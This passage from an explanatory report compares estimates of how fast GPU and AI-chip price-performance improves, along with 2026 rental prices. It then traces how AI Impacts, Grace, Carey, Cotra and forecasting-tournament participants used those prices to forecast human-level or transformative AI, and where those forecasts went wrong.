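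The table converts the main rates to the time a tenfold change takes. The ranges for Epoch's 2022 rates are 95% confidence intervals, and the range for the 2026 rate is a 90% interval.

| Estimate | Hardware | Growth per year | Tenfold time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs, single precision | 15–26% | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Near-cheapest GPUs, PassMark score | 21% | 12 |
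| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, single precision, release prices | 20% | 12.5 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs, single precision, current prices | 15% | 17 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All GPUs, single precision | 33% | 8.2 (7.5–9.0) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Each month's best GPU, single precision | 26% | 9.8 (8.5–11.7) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs used in machine learning, single precision | 40% | 6.9 (5.1–10.4) |
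| Epoch AI, 2022 | All GPUs, half precision | 35% | 7.6 (5.6–12.0) |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs, with server | 30% | 8.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average AI chip by spending, mixed formats | 49% | 5.8 (4.5–7.5) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, half precision | 41% | 6.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, single precision | 31% | 8.5 |

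The slowest rates are all for the cheapest hardware in single precision, which is what AI Impacts set out to measure. The fastest are for data-centre chips, or for GPUs that laboratories chose for machine learning.

### How far have prices fallen since 2017?

Rates of change can hide how little a price has moved, so it helps to compare price levels too. The $0.03 per GFLOPS that AI Impacts found in 2017 can be compared with the price of computing on newer consumer graphics cards and on the H100, for which Epoch uses a 2025 price of $26,000.

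*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, lists prices and speeds for two consumer cards and gives the H100's half-precision speed as 1,979 TFLOPS. That figure assumes sparsity; without it, the peak is half as high. A reader's comment on the post gives the H100's single-precision speed as 51 or 67 TFLOPS and also gives the RTX 4090's speed on tensor cores. The prices per GFLOPS are this report's own calculations.

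| Hardware | Price | Arithmetic | Peak TFLOPS | $ per GFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 | $270 | Single precision | 21.5 | 0.013 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | $1,600 | Single precision | 82.6 | 0.019 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | $1,600 | Half precision, tensor cores | 330 | 0.005 |
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 | Single precision | 51–67 | 0.39–0.51 |
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 | Half precision, tensor cores | 990 | 0.026 |

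The RX 7600 is the best comparison with 2017, because it is also a consumer card measured by its retail price and single-precision peak. Another commenter notes that Wikipedia had also picked it as the best value of 2023. Its price of $0.013 was 2.4 times lower than the 2017 minimum of $0.03 after roughly six years. At that rate, the price would fall tenfold in about 16 years. Two cards can't establish a trend, and the rounding of $0.03 alone means the result could be anywhere between 13 and 20 years. Adjusting for inflation would shorten it. Still, 16 years is at the slow end of AI Impacts' range. At Epoch's rate for each month's best card, the price would have fallen to about $0.007 over the same period.

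In single precision, the H100 costs 13 to 17 times as much per GFLOPS as the cheapest card of 2017. Nvidia designed it for matrix multiplication in short number formats, and Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to such formats. For that work it costs $0.026 per GFLOPS, which is near the 2017 price but buys a different type of operation. The best-value GPU in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data costs $0.02 per GFLOPS in half precision and $0.04 in single, even with tensor cores. Therefore, no Nvidia data-centre GPU with a known launch price had matched the 2017 consumer card in single precision.

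A more natural predecessor for the H100 is the V100 of 2017. At the rumoured price of $150,000 for a server with eight V100s, tensor-core performance cost $0.15 per GFLOPS. The H100's price per GFLOPS is just over a sixth of that, partly because the V100 figure includes the server and the H100 figure does not.

Google's TPU v6e seems much cheaper. Epoch's figure of 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar is about $0.004 per GFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation). But Epoch based this figure on its estimate of what Google pays its manufacturing partners. AI Impacts was estimating the lowest price at which anyone could buy, and an outside customer would pay more than Google does. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to other companies, but Epoch's data does not yet include those sales.

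### Rents rose in 2026

All these trends compare newer hardware with older hardware, but the price of using a given chip can still rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Over three years of continuous use, the later rate comes to almost $62,000, or $0.06 per GFLOPS in half precision (own calculation). In November 2026, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, put the increase over the past year at nearly 60% and mentioned tighter credit as one possible reason.

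The rise may already be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in late 2026. Epoch's 2026 series would not show swings like these even if it extended past 2025, because it uses purchase prices and holds each chip's price constant, except for the H100 and H200.

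## How were the prices used to date human-level AI?

AI Impacts used its prices to estimate when "human-level hardware" would arrive, meaning a machine that computes as much as a human brain and costs no more per hour than a human worker. Katja Grace's estimates in April 2015 ranged from a date already past to 2055, and the group's 2017 estimates ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Later forecasters estimated the cost of training an AI rather than running one, and the price of hardware mattered much less in their calculations.

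### The 2015 calculation

In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) multiplied the brain's speed in FLOPS, taken from three earlier estimates, by the hourly price of one FLOPS. That price was about $10⁻¹³, which is the first survey's $3 per GFLOPS spread over three years.

Hans Moravec had put the brain at 100 million MIPS. To convert this to FLOPS, Grace used a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found in data on real computers:

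- MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89 = 2.3 × (10⁸)^0.89 ≈ 3 × 10⁷, or 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS
- 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS × $10⁻¹³ per FLOPS-hour = $3 per hour

The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. Grace used the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. The simplest level includes neurons and the signals between them, the next adds each cell's electrical behaviour, and the most detailed adds the cell's chemistry.

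Grace then asked how long each cost would take to fall to $100 an hour, assuming costs fall tenfold every four years. The last column of the table shows the same calculation using the rate AI Impacts later found in PassMark's data, a tenfold fall every 12 years (own calculation).

| Brain estimate | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Years to $100 an hour, 4-year tenfold time | Years to $100 an hour, 12-year tenfold time |
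|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 4 | 12 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 12 | 36 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical | 10²² | $1 billion | 28 | 84 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 40 | 120 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates give dates of 2027, 2043 and 2055 at Grace's rate, and 2051, 2099 and 2135 at the slower rate, which triples the wait in each case.

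Uncertainty about the price of a GFLOPS also matters, but less. If the right price was $0.03 rather than $3, every cost in the table is a hundred times too high. Correcting this would make the future dates up to 8 years earlier at the four-year rate, or up to 24 years earlier at the 12-year rate (own calculation).

Grace also had to decide what counts as affordable. Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and that until then the owners of big computers would use them on problems no human could solve. Grace replied that a machine able to do $50-an-hour work for three years should be worth about $1 million. This thousandfold difference moves the date by 12 years if prices fall tenfold every four years, and by 36 years if they fall tenfold every 12 years.

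### The 2017 timeline

Grace's brain estimates span more than eleven orders of magnitude, so AI Impacts also estimated the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer moves information around a network. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, a range that spans a factor of only 36. That performance would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015.

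AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) treats this communication speed as a proxy for computing speed and arrives at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS for the brain. It then calculates the time T until human-level hardware:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

- H is the FLOPS per dollar that hardware needs to compete with a human. At $100 an hour, three years of continuous human work would cost $2.6 million. Dividing the brain's FLOPS by this sum gives 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar.
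- C is what hardware offered in 2017, 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOPS per dollar. This is the range of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS turned upside down.
- R is the yearly growth factor of price-performance, 1.16 to 1.78. The low end is a tenfold gain every 16 years and the high end a tenfold gain every four.

The earliest date combines the lowest H with the highest C, and the latest does the reverse:

- log₁.₁₆(0.4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 30 × 10⁹) = −14 years
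- log₁.₁₆(13 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.3 × 10⁹) = 41 years

Both lines use the slow growth rate because slower progress makes a future date later and a past date earlier. With R at 1.78, the range narrows to between −3.5 and 10.5 years (own calculation).

AI Impacts warned that the width of such an interval means little, because it had combined several ranges that were already vague. It also ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each input, which gave −14 to 22 years for the TEPS-based brain estimates and −31 to 99 years for a much wider set. Weighting the two at 60% and 40%, it estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

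### The same calculation with an H100

With the 16-bit speed and 2025 price of Nvidia's H100, the 2017 formula gives (own calculation):

- C = 990 × 10¹² ÷ 26,000 = 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar
- H ÷ C = 0.1 to 3.4

A ratio below 1 means that the hardware is already good enough. The H100 beats the low end of AI Impacts' brain range tenfold and misses the high end by a factor of 3.4. Spread over three years, the chip costs about $1 an hour, so a brain's worth of computing would cost between $10 and $340 an hour. The RTX 4090, a consumer card, does better, and on its tensor cores it beats even the high end.

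If AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's computing power was roughly right, and if peak 16-bit speed is the right measure, human-level hardware has arrived. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, because in single precision the H100 misses even the low end by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Renting the chip at the March 2026 rate of $2.35 an hour, instead of buying it, raises the 16-bit cost to between $24 and $800 an hour.

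Another problem is that AI Impacts derived the brain range from an estimate of the brain's communication performance, measured in TEPS. Tensor cores speed up arithmetic but don't move data between chips any faster, so a rack of H100s could match the brain range in FLOPS and still fall short in TEPS.

Grace's 2027 date, which required 10¹⁸ FLOPS for $100 an hour, can be checked in the same way. On Nvidia's RTX 4090s, released in 2022, that much computing power costs about $185 an hour at peak tensor-core speed (own calculation), so the forecast looks close. But much of the apparent fall in price since 2015 comes from the change in how speed is measured.

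### How much computing does a brain need?

Joseph Carlsmith studied this question for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
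- finding a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scaling up
- deriving an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the physics of computation
- using the brain's communication capacity, as AI Impacts had done

Carlsmith gave most weight to the first, which made 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS seem plausible. He had not vetted the fourth. Overall he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

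Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures fall inside Carlsmith's plausible range, as does the lower part of AI Impacts' 2017 range. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Their other two exceed 10²¹, so the late dates in Grace's table, 2043 and 2055, rest on brain estimates that Carlsmith considered unlikely. An H100 provides 10¹⁵ FLOPS for $1 an hour, so computing at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range costs $100 an hour, which is Grace's threshold (own calculation).

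The figures differ so much partly because they are estimates of different things. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating a physical brain, and a simulation may use most of its computation on details that don't contribute to thinking. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, makes this argument for preferring the lower estimates. The argument seems right for anyone interested in what a machine can do. Still, Carlsmith's evidence is tentative. He is a philosopher by training, he found no consensus in neuroscience, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk favoured low estimates. He also assumed that memory and bandwidth would be plentiful, which they often are not.

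### What if the software is missing?

Grace accepted that a computer as fast as a brain does nothing useful without the right program, and described two extremes. The brain might use simple methods, in which case somebody with enough hardware would soon stumble on them. Or it might depend on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware could replace. Most possibilities lie in between, with hardware and software both helping. Grace argued that because nobody knew how much hardware mattered, human-level AI was still disproportionately likely to arrive when human-level hardware did.

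Grace wrote that if the world had clearly passed human-level hardware without human-level AI, one could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important, and might then expect a longer wait. In 2017, AI Impacts took the fair chance that the world had already passed this threshold as some evidence against hardware mattering so much.

The reply is sound, but only if the threshold is narrow enough for people to notice when they pass it. Grace's dates were spread over half a century, a range she called a "haze". An event that could happen at any time in fifty years only slightly raises the odds of human-level AI in any one year.

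Machine learning made the software objection more definite. Developers now produce most of an AI's abilities by training rather than writing them by hand, and training takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A forecast of when training becomes affordable therefore includes at least part of the cost of finding the software.

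### From running a mind to training one

OpenAI had found that the computing used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Ryan Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could pay for that growth. The price of computing was falling far more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 or 12 years according to AI Impacts' estimates. From these figures, Carey calculated that the largest experiment was becoming ten times as expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost would rise from about $10 million, for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, to $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five to six years.

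Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in computing per year. Computing grew tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1.03 tenfold increases per year. With the correct figure, the $200 billion experiment arrives after 4.5 to 5.5 years (own calculation). With either figure, the choice between AI Impacts' two rates changes Carey's result by only about a year, because spending was growing so fast that falling prices hardly affected it. In Grace's calculation, the same choice triples the wait.

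Carey's milestone was the computing needed to run a brain for the eighteen years of a childhood. At 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the median of the brain estimates AI Impacts had collected, this is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOPS. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days. If OpenAI's trend held, experiments would reach the milestone within 3.5 years.

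The trend did not hold. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, needed about 10²³ operations, similar to AlphaGo Zero's total of 1.6 × 10²³ (converted for this report). Carey had presented the figures as upper limits and said that growth could stop sooner.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, offered a much fuller model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), though she described its numbers as "very much in flux". She estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, using six biological comparisons, or "anchors". These included the computing a brain does in a lifetime and the computing all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She then forecast when a developer could afford that many operations. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of forum posts, breaks this forecast into three factors that multiply together: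 operations per dollar, dollars spent, and the gain from better algorithms.

For the first factor, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, or fall tenfold every 8.3 years, and level off after a millionfold improvement. She suggested that the next gains might include a threefold gain from more efficient transistors, a sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning, and three twofold gains from cheaper production and sales. She thought this combined 144-fold improvement was possible in about 20 years.

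She did not list AI Impacts' price estimates among her reasons for the 2.5-year figure. She weighed a recent doubling time of three to four years against the faster and much longer trend before it, and a technical adviser told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a large improvement. The recent trend she describes agrees with AI Impacts' 10 to 16 years per tenfold gain, but that is not evidence that the estimates influenced her. The documented links concern other parts of her model. She drew on Carlsmith's brain estimates, for which AI Impacts had shared unpublished research, and on a summary of Grace's 2013 paper on algorithms.

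*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a forum post from 2022, called Cotra's 2.5-year halving time too optimistic and predicted that prices would halve every three to four years or more slowly. It also objected that Cotra had used a single number for each factor, so her final probabilities left out her uncertainty about all three. One reader replied that the price of computing for AI could fall faster than the general price because of specialised chips and shorter number formats.

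### A tournament question about one GFLOPS

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute posed almost exactly AI Impacts' question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The question was what the lowest price of one GFLOPS on a widely used processor would be at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

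Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's assumptions. The superforecasters' answers implied that the price of computing power would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. At that rate it would fall tenfold every 13.6 years, which is in the middle of AI Impacts' 2017 range. Over 25 years, prices would fall about 70-fold at the superforecasters' rate and 1,000-fold at Cotra's (own calculation). Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question, since Cotra counted gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, and the forecasters did not.

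Hardware had already surpassed the forecasts for 2024 when Hadshar analysed them in 2023. The best price-performance on sale at the time was outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was also too pessimistic, but closer.

The teams' written rationales help explain the miss. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question linked to, and so predicted future prices worse than those already achieved.

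The wrong starting price also casts doubt on the 4.1-year halving time. If the forecasters chose their 2050 price independently of the starting price, the price would have less far to fall from its true, lower 2024 level, so the halving time would be longer. If they extrapolated from the wrong price, the halving time is unaffected. The rationales contain both kinds of reasoning. Some teams projected a tenfold gain per decade, while others considered optical computing, a war over Taiwan or the limits of physics. One team suspected that FLOPS would stop being the measure that matters, because future gains would come from memory.

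One team in the tournament did cite AI Impacts' work on a separate question, about the cost of the largest AI experiment. It gave Carey's post as a reason to expect spending growth to stop. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, which was also out of date by 2023.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, followed by the slower fall in prices.

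### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

By 2026, several years of data were available to check Cotra's assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of the price of computing and the willingness to spend were close. Her brain-based anchors also held up, in that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the model's result.

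Cotra's large error was in algorithms. She had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. That is a gain of 68% a year (own calculation), which she lowered because she expected slower progress on a general task than on a narrow one. Later research found that progress was faster for frontier AI, where much more room for improvement remained. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this factor than on any other.

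Cotra and Davidson expected effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth on a logarithmic scale (own calculation). Davidson's model gives 2030 as the date for human-level AI when Epoch's figures replace the original ones.

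With Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years, cheaper hardware accounts for only about an eighth of that 10.7-fold yearly growth, again on a logarithmic scale. Using the slowest rate AI Impacts found, a tenfold price drop in 17 years, would lower the yearly growth to about 9.3-fold (own calculation). The same change to Grace's 2015 calculation would make every wait more than four times as long.
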